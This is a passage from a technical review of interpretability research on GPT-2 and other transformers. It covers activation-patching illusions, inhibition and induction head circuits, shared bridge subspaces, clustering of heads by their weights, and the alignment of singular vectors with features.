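Their example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The second number is always zero in normal use, so the output is $x$ and comes entirely from the third. The network's state for the input 1 is (1, 0, 1). Patching in its state for the input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first number, which has no effect on the output, and adds half of it to the second, which opens a path that the network does not otherwise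 use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, in the feed-forward block of layer 8. This block lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, but contributes little to the circuit. It has 3,072 hidden activations and an output of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space cannot affect anything later. Using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect, they found one that appeared to encode the order of the names. The table compares it with directions in the residual stream after layer 8 and with Merullo and colleagues' result:

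| What the patch replaces | Logit-difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction the mover heads' attention is most sensitive to | 111.5% | 45.1% |
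| Inhibition heads' directions (Merullo and colleagues) | 97.5% | 35% |

The trained direction in the feed-forward block looks illusory because replacing the whole activation does not help and most of the effect disappears without the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. The trained direction in the residual stream passes both tests. Makelov and colleagues consider directions there less prone to the illusion because every earlier component at that position writes into the same vector and none can bypass the patch.

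Merullo and colleagues compare their 97.5% with the −8% in the first row. This makes the contrast look larger than it is, because the illusory direction reaches 46.7%. Even a large effect would not rule out an illusion. Their deletion experiment would not rule one out by itself either, because removing the direction (1, 1, 0) from the small network also changes its output, from $x$ to 0.

Better evidence supports them. The inhibition heads pass the test that the feed-forward block fails, because Wang and colleagues had already shown that changing what these heads send to the mover heads' queries shifts attention towards the subject. Makelov and colleagues also found that the inhibition heads write into the residual-stream direction that the researchers had trained. Merullo and colleagues obtained their directions by decomposing the weights and selected them by how strongly a later head reads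 them, rather than training them to have an effect.

Training a direction can inflate its measured effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined why learned directions often change the output more than replacing the whole state does. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Training that rewards a larger effect finds such parts. When they changed only the training objective, to target the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. In the table, the trained residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% versus 123.6%). The inhibition heads' directions have smaller effects than the whole stream, but this comparison is approximate because the two experiments patched different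 places.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, not as illusions. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' test can reject a correct explanation. In the small network, the third number carries the signal, but removing the disconnected part of its direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8 if the remaining direction is not rescaled to length one. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the illusory direction also gives 5, so the test cannot tell the two directions apart in this network.

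Wu and colleagues also argue that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% amounts to finding nothing, given that GPT-2 solves the task about 92% of the time. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own. The criticism applies less to the 35% for the inhibition heads' directions, though that is still well below the 54.8% for the whole residual stream.

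### An index for items in a list

With two names, the inhibition signal only has to distinguish the first from the second. On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are active mainly in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong, for example when they attend from a comma to earlier items. Merullo and colleagues therefore designed a task with more than two candidates. The first sentence names several objects to buy, and the second lists them in the order they are bought but stops before the last. If the objects are a pencil, a cup and an apple, and the second sentence mentions the apple and the pencil, the model should continue with "cup". The second list is in random order, so continuing a repeated pattern is not enough.

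The test used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small got 64% right with three objects and did worse as the lists grew, partly because it tends to choose the last object whether or not it is correct. The inhibition heads attended to the objects that had already occurred twice.

Scaling one component could now move head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object, not to those in between. The researchers then scaled three components together (7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1), leaving out head 7.3's component because it had mattered least. They tried all 9,261 combinations of multiples from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 and recorded which object received the most attention for each.

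In the resulting three-dimensional space, one region makes head 9.9 attend to the first object and another to the last, with a wedge between them for each of the other objects. The wedges narrow as objects are added, and at about nine or ten objects they begin to break up.

To test whether a better signal would improve the answers, Merullo and colleagues set the three components to values from the region for the correct object. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. Choosing the region requires knowing the answer's position, so this is not a way to make the model better at the task. But it does show that the model fails partly because it doesn't produce the right signal, since the mover head can often find the correct object when it receives one.

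Merullo and colleagues interpret the remaining errors as a sign that the space can distinguish only a limited number of positions. The errors are consistent with this, but long lists may also be difficult for other reasons, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right. Larger models show a similar but slower decline, and Pythia-6.9B remains accurate up to about ten objects. It is not known whether these models use the same mechanism.

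### Looking for connections without a known circuit

So far, the researchers knew which heads to examine, but component scores can also suggest where to look. Starting from component 7.9.6 alone, Merullo and colleagues ranked the heads that write into it or read from it, and much of the known circuit stood out. They judged this by eye from plots, but the same plots for whole matrices were too noisy to use.

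They then searched for other components that head 9.9 reads strongly. The highest score belonged to 8.3.0, in a head that nobody had linked to copying. In this case the head's largest component does have the strongest connection. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In prompts that mention a noun and later a verb, it gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suit the verb, such as "book" when the verb is "reading", and about 5% to nouns that do not.

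The role of 8.3.0 is less clear. Adding a large multiple of its write direction raised head 9.9's attention to the word that head 8.3 had selected only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent across examples. Deleting the component lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Scores for pairs of heads help identify which pairs are worth investigating, but experiments on real text are still needed to establish what those heads do.

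Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, studied how heads in the same circuit read signals from earlier heads. They decomposed each QK matrix into 64 components and calculated how much each component contributes to the attention score between two particular tokens. Many contributions cancel out, so they discarded as noise the largest set that adds up to zero or less. Usually no more than 20 components remained, and often only two or three.

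Many earlier heads seemed to influence mover head 9.9 when all components were included, but inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 stood out when only the selected components were. Removing the signal between two heads usually made the model worse at the task and strengthening it made the model better, even though these interventions changed the residual stream vector so little that its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.999. Because the two studies were independent, these results support the general finding that heads communicate through few directions.

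Franco and Crovella also point out that a composition score based only on weights is the same for every text, even though the components a head uses depend on the input. Merullo and colleagues chose one or two components by hand in each case, but a head's other components may have quite different uses, as Ahmad and colleagues later found in mover head 9.6.

### Pythia-160M and rotary position encoding

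Merullo and colleagues found the same kind of signal in Pythia-160M, a model similar in size to GPT-2 small. Using path patching, they identified one inhibition head, 6.6, which affects mover head 9.5. A single component, 6.6.2, again carried most of the signal. An induction head in an earlier layer had a high value-composition score with this component. Induction heads can therefore contribute to a signal carried by one direction, which fits their unusual role in GPT-2's circuit.

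The researchers took component 6.6.2 from the fully trained Pythia model and added it to the same head in published checkpoints from earlier in training. Adding it made the model better at avoiding the repeated name, and subtracting it made the model worse. This is evidence that the direction keeps its meaning for at least part of training.

However, they could not repeat the whole weight analysis on Pythia. GPT-2 adds position information to the embeddings, so each head has one QK matrix for all positions. Pythia uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The attention score then contains a rotation $R_{i-j}$ between the two weight matrices:

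$$x_i^T\, W_Q^T\, R_{i-j}\, W_K\, x_j.$$

The product of the weights is different for every distance between tokens, so there is no single QK matrix to decompose or to use in a composition score. Value composition does not have this problem, because the model does not rotate values. Merullo and colleagues suggest comparing an earlier head's output with the query and key matrices separately, but did not test this.

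### No outlier in the induction pair

Merullo and colleagues tested key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 of GPT-2 small, and no component of head 4.11 stood out. Their evidence for communication along one or two directions therefore covers query and value composition, but not key composition, the connection that defines an induction circuit.

The two heads may still communicate. In the worked example with four tokens, the connection is perfect, but all four directions matter equally. Every nonzero component of the previous-token head therefore has the same score of 0.5 with the induction head's keys, and there is no outlier. Looking for one exceptional component can only reveal a connection that is concentrated in a few directions.

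The difference may lie in how much information the heads have to pass on. Whether a token is a repetition, or whether to avoid the first or second name, has only two possible values, which fit on a line. An induction head has to recognise which of about 50,000 tokens came before each position, which may need many directions. Franco and Crovella observed a similar contrast in how heads compute their attention. Duplicate-token head 3.0, which has to check whether two tokens are identical, used a broad set of QK components. Head 4.11 copies the identity of the preceding token, but its attention only has to find the preceding position, and for that it used mainly one component.

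A test of a single pair of heads is also narrow. Wang and colleagues found two previous-token heads that affect the keys of the induction heads in this circuit. The small model of Singh and colleagues had three previous-token heads, and each was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. If several heads supply the same information to several others, the connection may be visible only in a comparison of the whole subspaces they write to and read from.

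## The subspace shared by previous-token heads and induction heads

If no single component links head 4.11 to head 5.5, we can compare all the directions one head writes to with all the directions the other reads from. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) made this comparison in a small model and then in ten pretrained ones in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. They propose that previous-token heads and induction heads communicate through a shared low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, the bridge subspace.

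### Alignment in a two-layer model

The small model had two layers with one attention head each, no feed-forward blocks and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Its training sequences were 64 tokens long and used a vocabulary of 64 tokens, some much more common than others. Each sequence contained two copies of a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens, with other random tokens around them. Every training step used new sequences.

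Song and colleagues also tested the model on unfamiliar sequences, in which all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens. At first the model learned only which tokens were common, and this reduced its errors on familiar sequences but not on unfamiliar ones. At about step 2,000, it abruptly began to copy on both kinds. A one-layer model was still at the first stage after 20,000 steps, and its predicted probabilities almost matched the token frequencies.

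At the same step, the first head's write directions aligned with the directions from which the second head reads its keys. Two measures showed this. The first uses the product $M = W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$, the same matrix as in the composition score for keys. The diagonal score is

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of } M_{ii} - \text{mean of all } M_{ij}}{\text{standard deviation of all } M_{ij}}.$$

If $M$ is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise, the attention score between a current token $x$ and a recorded token $y$ is roughly proportional to $x \cdot y$. The head then attends most to positions whose recorded token resembles the current one, as induction requires.

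The second measure compares subspaces. Let the columns of $U$ be the ten key-side singular vectors of the second head's QK matrix with the largest singular values, and let the columns of $V$ be the first head's ten strongest write directions. The subspace-matching score is

$$\sigma_{\max}(U^T V),$$

the largest singular value of $U^T V$. It equals the cosine of the angle between the best-matching pair of directions, one from each subspace.

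The worked example with four tokens has a diagonal score of 1.86. Its subspace-matching score is 1 when comparing the four directions each head uses, because the previous-token head writes into exactly the slot from which the induction head reads its keys.

The subspace-matching score needs a baseline because the best-matching directions in two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space already have a cosine of about 0.67. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the baseline is about 0.2. The score also reaches 1 as soon as the subspaces share a single direction, so it cannot distinguish one shared direction from ten. Song and colleagues therefore also computed the root mean square of all ten singular values and saw a similar pattern. One shared direction would raise this average only from about 0.40 to 0.48 in the 64-dimensional model, so the alignment there probably involves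 several directions.

The alignment is specific to learning the copying rule and does not come from low training error in general. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the model did not learn to copy unfamiliar sequences within 20,000 steps. With a pool of 100, it memorised the segments instead, and both measures developed very differently.

### The bridge subspace in pretrained models

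The pretrained models ranged from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B, and included Llama-2-7B and Pythia-7B. To find previous-token and induction heads, Song and colleagues gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the same 25 tokens. They ranked all heads by attention to the preceding token and, separately, by attention to the token that induction would copy. The write directions of the top previous-token heads aligned much better with the key-side directions of the top induction heads than they did in random pairs of heads from the same model.

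The experiments that followed used only heads that belonged to at least one pair with a diagonal score of 2.3 or more. This threshold is demanding, since unrelated matrices of GPT-2's size typically score within about 0.04 of zero. If $M$ acts along only $k$ directions, the diagonal score cannot exceed $\sqrt{k+1}$, so a score of 2.3 requires at least five directions. They need not be equally strong, because one strong match and many weak ones can add up to the same score.

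The resulting lists for GPT-2 include both head 4.11 and head 5.5. They also include head 9.3 as a previous-token head, but it cannot send anything to the selected induction heads because none of them comes after layer 9. Two heads' weights can therefore match well even when the heads do not communicate.

In an ideal case, all previous-token heads would write into one subspace and all induction heads would read their keys from it. Their matrices would then have the form

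$$W_{OV} = B A^T + \text{noise}, \qquad W_{QK} = A B^T + \text{noise},$$

where the columns of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The previous-token head reads a token from the subspace $A$ and writes it into $B$. The induction head compares what it finds in $B$ with the current token in $A$. In the worked example, $A$ is the slot for the current token and $B$ the slot for the previous one. Redwood's researchers had described the same arrangement in their two-layer models.

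Song and colleagues estimated the bridge subspace $B$ by stacking the QK matrices of a model's selected induction heads into one tall matrix and computing its singular value decomposition. The input-side singular vectors with the largest singular values are the directions from which these heads collectively read their keys most strongly. The researchers kept 50 of these vectors in GPT-2 small. In the other models, the number they kept was about a twentieth of the residual stream's width, or 200 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B.

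They then edited the quarter of all heads with the strongest induction attention, which in GPT-2 small is 36 heads. One edit removed the bridge subspace from what these heads could read as keys, and the other removed everything else:

$$W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}(I - BB^T) \quad \text{(remove)}, \qquad W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}BB^T \quad \text{(keep)}.$$

The test was to continue a random segment that had already appeared twice. Removing the subspace greatly reduced accuracy, while keeping only the subspace reduced it only mildly.

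The second result is more informative than the first. Removing the directions that induction heads read most strongly should damage copying whether or not the heads share them. But GPT-2's ten selected induction heads, with 64 dimensions each, could together read keys from 640 dimensions, and 50 were nearly enough for copying. However, a model often has more induction heads than it needs, so a few heads whose directions happen to dominate the estimate might be enough to sustain copying.

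In some models, part of the sharing comes from the architecture. In Falcon-7B, all heads in a layer use the same key weights, and the ten selected induction heads are all in layer 5. Mistral-7B shares key weights among groups of four heads, and its six selected induction heads are in only two of these groups. GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B give every head its own key weights, so they are better evidence that training produces a common subspace.

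When Song and colleagues exchanged QK matrices among the selected induction heads, or OV matrices among the selected previous-token heads, the probability of the correct token fell only modestly. Replacing the same matrices with ones from other, randomly chosen heads reduced it much more. They found similar results on three other tasks, including one where the model repeats a list of lower-case words in capitals.

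They interpret this as evidence that the heads are interchangeable because they use the same subspace, but separate subspaces could give the same result. One previous-token head might write into a subspace P that one induction head reads from, while a second previous-token head writes into a different subspace Q that another induction head reads from. If the two induction heads exchanged QK matrices, each would still find the right token through the other subspace. Exchanging the OV matrices of the two previous-token heads would also be harmless, because both heads attend to the same position and the same information would still reach P and Q. In Falcon-7B, only one previous-token head met the threshold, so it could not be exchanged with another. The shuffling shows that the heads perform the same function, while the evidence for one common subspace comes mainly from the "keep" edit and from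 the alignment across many pairs.

### Why token identity needs many directions

GPT-2's induction pair may have no outlier component because representing a token's identity requires many directions, whereas a signal with two values needs only one. The bridge subspace is consistent with this explanation, and a rough calculation supports it, but no experiment has tested it directly.

Suppose every token has a random direction in the shared subspace, and the attention score is 10 times the cosine between the current token and the recorded one. The context contains one position with a matching token and 500 positions with other tokens, all different. On average, the softmax then distributes attention roughly as follows:

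| Directions in the shared subspace | Attention on the matching position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 50 | 94% |

With one direction, a token can only be on one side or the other, so about half of the 500 wrong tokens match the right one perfectly. With 50 directions, most wrong tokens are nearly perpendicular to it. A head can partly make up for a small subspace with larger attention scores. If an exact match scores 20 instead of 10, attention to the right token rises to 93% with ten directions, but is only about 2% with two. The calculation therefore rules out one or two directions, but it doesn't show that the number must be 50.

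The directions also need roughly similar weights. If one had a much larger weight than the rest, any token that resembled the right one along that direction would receive almost the same score. With similar weights, no component of the previous-token head stands out, as in the worked example with four tokens.

This would reconcile the two sets of results on GPT-2, but the evidence for it is still indirect. Nobody has tested whether the components of head 4.11 that write into the 50-dimensional subspace carry token identity to head 5.5, or measured how accuracy falls as these components are deleted one by one.

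### Whether previous-token heads share a subspace with each other

If there were a common bridge subspace, different previous-token heads would also write into similar directions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared such heads in a small language model and found little overlap. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six 128-dimensional heads. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, the same as GPT-2 small's.

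The paper's main method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. Unlike the components of a singular value decomposition, the pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The method trains them so that, on any given input, the model still works when all but a few of them are partly or fully removed.

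One head in the model's second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, and most other heads in that layer do so less strongly. In all of these heads, this behaviour comes largely from one piece of the layer's query weights and one piece of its key weights. The two pieces are active on nearly every token and interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Finding the preceding position therefore seems to require very few directions, as Franco and Crovella had also observed for head 4.11 in GPT-2.

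What the heads move from that position is a separate question, and here Bushnaq and colleagues compared whole OV matrices. For the directions that a head writes to, they formed the matrix $G = W_{OV} W_{OV}^T$, and for the directions it reads from, $W_{OV}^T W_{OV}$. They measured the similarity of two heads $a$ and $b$ by

$$\frac{\langle G_a, G_b \rangle}{\lVert G_a \rVert_F\, \lVert G_b \rVert_F},$$

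where the numerator multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the results. The measure is 1 if two heads use the same directions with the same relative strengths, and 0 if their subspaces are perpendicular. The researchers also gave more weight to directions along which the model's activations vary a lot.

The heads' read subspaces were about as similar as those of random matrices, or slightly less similar, and their write subspaces were about as similar as those of random matrices, or slightly more similar. Bushnaq and colleagues say this "weakly suggests" that the heads use distinct subspaces. One possible reason is that several heads can together move more information about the previous token than one head could.

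At first sight this contradicts the bridge subspace, but the two studies compared different things:

| | Song and colleagues | Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten pretrained models, 124 million to 9 billion parameters | One four-layer model, 67 million parameters |
| Heads compared | Previous-token heads with induction heads | Heads of one layer with each other |
| Choice of heads | Strongest attention patterns, then a threshold for matching weights | Any tendency to attend to the preceding token |
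| Measure of overlap | Best match among the strongest directions | Overall similarity of all directions |
| Result | Strong alignment | About the chance level |

The difference between the measures could by itself produce opposite results for the same pair of heads. Suppose each head has 128 equally strong directions in a 768-dimensional space. If the heads are unrelated, their overall similarity averages 0.167. If they share exactly one direction and are otherwise unrelated, it rises only to 0.172, and with ten shared directions it rises to 0.22. The subspace-matching score reaches 1 with just one shared direction, provided that direction is among those compared. Overall similarity at the chance level also does not mean that the subspaces are separate, because two random 128-dimensional subspaces of this space overlap considerably.

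Heads can also write into different subspaces and still all reach the induction heads, which may read from several subspaces at once. Bushnaq and colleagues did not compare their heads with induction heads, and most of the heads they compared attend only weakly to the preceding token. Song and colleagues chose heads whose weights already matched, so their lists would leave out a previous-token head that serves another purpose and writes into a different subspace. Applying both measures to the same heads in GPT-2 would show whether the two results actually conflict.

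### Grouping heads by their weights

The heads in these comparisons came from tests of behaviour. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, started from the weights instead and calculated a composition score for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small in which the first could influence the second. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the study of the indirect-object circuit.)

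Wang proves that randomly rotating either head's directions gives a squared composition score that averages exactly $1/d$ in a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, whatever the singular values. For GPT-2 small, this corresponds to a score of 0.036. Pairs of heads in a randomly initialised model score close to that level. In the trained model, 55% of pairs have key-composition scores at least two standard deviations above that level, and 34% have scores at least two standard deviations below it.

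Almost every pair differs from chance, so Wang kept only those that scored exceptionally high compared with other pairs of the same composition type and the same distance in layers. This left 1,051 connections out of 28,512 candidates. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five groups, each with more internal connections than expected by chance.

One group of 30 heads contained all five of GPT-2's strongest induction heads. The previous-token head 4.11 had the highest key-composition score with each of them. Merullo and colleagues had found such whole-matrix scores too noisy, but most of the connections they studied used one or two directions, which hardly affect the score. A match along many directions raises it clearly. If the connection uses many directions, we would therefore expect head 4.11 to be prominent in Wang's scores and have no outlier component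 with head 5.5, as it does. Wang also removed the parts of the weights that layer normalisation cancels, which may have made the scores less noisy.

### Removing a group of heads

To test whether the group is responsible for induction, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens, then repeated them. The average loss was 12.61 on the first copy and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40 from copying. Mean-ablating all 30 heads eliminated 94.7% of this gain, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically eliminated 2–3%. Ablating only the five strongest induction heads eliminated 60.8%.

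The remaining 25 heads were also important, and their effects did not simply add up:

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Share of the gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| Five strongest induction heads | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Removing head 4.11 has little effect as long as the other 24 heads are present. Removing only those 24 is not clearly more damaging than removing random heads, since removing one of the five random control sets destroyed 36.1% of the gain. But removing all 25 stops most copying, even though the five strongest induction heads remain. The simplest explanation is that other heads in the group can supply the same information as head 4.11, much as the previous-token heads in Singh and colleagues' small model could substitute for each other.

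Some of the other heads may also do induction. Song and colleagues list ten induction heads for GPT-2. The first five are the same as Wang's, and one of the other five, head 9.6, belongs to the group. The 60.8% therefore measures what the model loses without its five strongest induction heads, rather than without all of them.

Wang repeated the ablation in five more models. The last two columns give the typical effect of removing random sets of the same size. One kind of set had the same number of heads in each layer as the group, and the other came entirely from outside the group:

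| Model | Heads in group | Five strongest induction heads | Group without them | Whole group | Random, same layers | Random, outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
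| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means the model predicted the second copy worse than the first. In three of the models, the group did not contain all five strongest induction heads, so "group without them" excludes only the ones it did contain.

The results are clearest for GPT-2 small and medium. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five strongest induction heads has almost no effect, while removing the group stops nearly all copying. A search for individual heads would therefore have missed most of the mechanism. The contrast with the random sets is similar but weaker in Pythia-160M.

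The other models provide weaker evidence. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads is almost as harmful as removing the group, and Wang treats the model as a caveat. In GPT-2 large, the group contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing it raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, so the damage goes far beyond copying. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of 1,024 heads. These are so concentrated in certain layers that half of each layer-matched random set had to come from the group, which explains the 90.5%.

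Wang formed the groups from the weights but used the induction heads' behaviour to decide which group to remove, and did not ablate the other groups for comparison. The random sets from outside the group are a partial control. Removing them had little effect in GPT-2 small, which shows that copying does not depend on just any 30 heads, but removing another closely connected group might do more damage than removing a random set.

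### Two directions that induction cannot do without

Wang also found that removing two directions from the residual stream stops most copying, which seems to contradict the idea that copying uses many directions. Wang started with the ten directions that all of a model's attention heads, together with its embedding and unembedding, read from or write to most strongly. Of these, Wang chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens, and deleted them before every layer and before the unembedding.

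In GPT-2 small, this deletion destroyed 92.3% of the gain from copying, compared with 0.2% when two random directions were deleted. The loss on the first copy of the random tokens rose only from 12.56 to 12.84, but the loss on the second copy rose from 0.25 to 11.89. Across six models, the deletion destroyed between 82% and 96% of the gain. The six exclude GPT-Neo because deleting even two random directions destroyed most of its copying.

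The effect is more specific in GPT-2 small than in the three Pythia models. The loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 in GPT-2 small, but by 8 to 10 in the Pythia models, which could then barely predict text.

The deletion shows that copying depends on the two directions, but it doesn't show that they carry the identity of the copied token. Wang selected them because they carry position rather than tokens, and a previous-token head uses position to find the preceding token. If it attends to the wrong place, it records the wrong token, and the induction head has nothing to match, no matter how many directions connect the two heads. Measuring the attention of head 4.11 after the deletion would test this explanation.

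## Why singular vectors would line up with features

Several experiments on GPT-2 worked because singular vectors seemed interpretable. One direction per inhibition head carried much of the inhibition signal, and many write directions gave readable lists of tokens. The definition of singular value decomposition gives no reason to expect this. The decomposition makes its directions perpendicular, but a model's features can point in any direction, and they can't all be perpendicular if there are more features than dimensions.

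Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, try to explain why the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix would line up with features. It would be surprising if even one did. If several do, the features must be nearly perpendicular to each other, which also needs an explanation.

### A toy model with an attention head

The toy model starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input lists the strengths of 20 features, some of them zero. The autoencoder learns a direction for each feature in a ten-dimensional space and represents the input as the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Features with overlapping directions are hard to tell apart, so reducing the reconstruction error pushes their directions apart. When the autoencoder was trained alone, the features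 settled into ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension.

Franco and colleagues then added an attention head that reads vectors built in this way. In the simplest run, the head had to attend from tokens with one particular feature to tokens with another. They trained the features and the head's weights together to minimize the sum of the reconstruction error and the attention error.

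After training, the QK matrix had only one large singular value. Its query-side singular vector pointed along the first feature and its key-side singular vector along the second. These two features had become perpendicular to all the others, so the remaining 18 had to share eight dimensions. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs of features, and each pair got its own component.

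A run with four pairs shows how this happens. The researchers made the pairs differ in importance by giving them different target scores. The query-side singular vector for the most important pair moved into place by about step 1,500, while the feature itself hardly moved. The next singular vector shifted until about step 4,000, and then the second feature abruptly turned perpendicular to the first. The other pairs followed in order of importance. So reducing the attention error moves the singular vectors towards the features, and reducing the reconstruction error moves the features apart.

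Franco and colleagues prove the second effect for a case with two pairs. If the first pair is already aligned and overlap is penalized, the second key-side feature ends up perpendicular to the first, as long as this position also allows the best possible attention.

The alignment in the toy model depends on the target scores being different. If all pairs had the same importance and their features were perpendicular, the singular values would be equal, as in the worked example with four tokens, and the decomposition could not pick out individual features. An induction head should match "James" about as readily as "Simon", so its token matching resembles the equal-importance case, where the toy model gives no reason to expect singular vectors to align with features.

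### What the theorem proves

The central theorem treats the features as fixed and lets only the head's weights change. Let the columns of $X$ be the features that can occur in the current token and the columns of $Y$ those that can occur in the attended token. Suppose the head should give a high score only when $x_1$ is present in the first and $y_1$ in the second. The trained QK matrix then has a single component, whose singular vectors are proportional to

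$$\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1, \qquad \text{where } \Sigma_X = XX^T \text{ and } \Sigma_Y = YY^T.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_X$ measures how strongly the features as a whole occupy each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, which statisticians call whitening, gives less weight to the directions that the features occupy most strongly.

Suppose there are only two query-side features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

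$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product of this vector with $x_1$ is 1, and with $x_2$ it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the head responds to the first feature and not to the second, even though they overlap. Scaled to length one, the singular vector is (0.8, −0.6), and its cosine similarity with $x_1$ is only 0.8. The best direction for detecting the feature is therefore slightly different from the direction in which the model stores it. Multiplying the unscaled vector by $\Sigma_X$ gives (1, 0) again.

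The two directions coincide if the features are isotropic, meaning that they fill all directions equally. $\Sigma_X$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so whitening changes only a vector's length. Features can be isotropic without being perpendicular, as with three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other.

The theorem proves less than its informal statement suggests. With more features than dimensions, no QK matrix can in general give a score of 1 to the right pair and 0 to every other pair. The proof therefore replaces this target with a matrix already built from the whitened features, and shows that this matrix is the only optimum of the training objective, so the whitening comes from the choice of target. The choice is reasonable, because no other matrix comes closer to the desired scores in total squared error, but the theorem doesn't show that a head would learn the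 whitened directions from the original all-or-nothing rule.

Real features are also far from isotropic. A further theorem guarantees approximate alignment when the departure from isotropy is small. The researchers measure this departure on a scale where zero means perfectly isotropic. If both sides of the head depart equally, the guarantee is informative only below about 0.11. Using 24,576 directions that other researchers had learned from GPT-2 small's activations, they estimated departures between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, which are too large for the guarantee to be informative for that model.

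To test that range, Franco and colleagues froze the toy model's features, stretched them along one random direction, and trained only the head. Even with a departure close to GPT-2's maximum, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. But in ten dimensions, a random direction already has a similarity of about 0.61 with the best of ten perpendicular ones, so the match is weaker than it sounds. Reversing the whitening improved it considerably, as the theorem would suggest. The features the head had to detect were perpendicular before the stretching, but those in GPT-2 may overlap in more complicated ways.

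### A few terms per attention score

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to compare with its singular vectors. Alignment does, however, have a consequence that one can check without such a list. Writing $q_k$ and $r_k$ for the query-side and key-side singular vectors, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (q_k \cdot x_i)(r_k \cdot x_j).$$

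If the singular vectors align with features, a term can be large only when the current token has the feature along $q_k$ and the attended token has the feature along $r_k$. Most tokens have few of the features that a given head detects, so a few terms should account for most of the score. Franco and Crovella observed this sparse attention decomposition in GPT-2 before any theory predicted it. They propose it as a hypothesis for heads that must detect low-dimensional signals.

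A head's attention depends on differences between scores, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged. Franco and colleagues therefore decompose the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens. They count the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches this difference. They also compute

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } |c_k|)^2}{\text{mean of } c_k^2},$$

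where $c_k$ are the terms. For 64 terms, $S$ is 1 if all have the same size and 1/64 if only one is nonzero.

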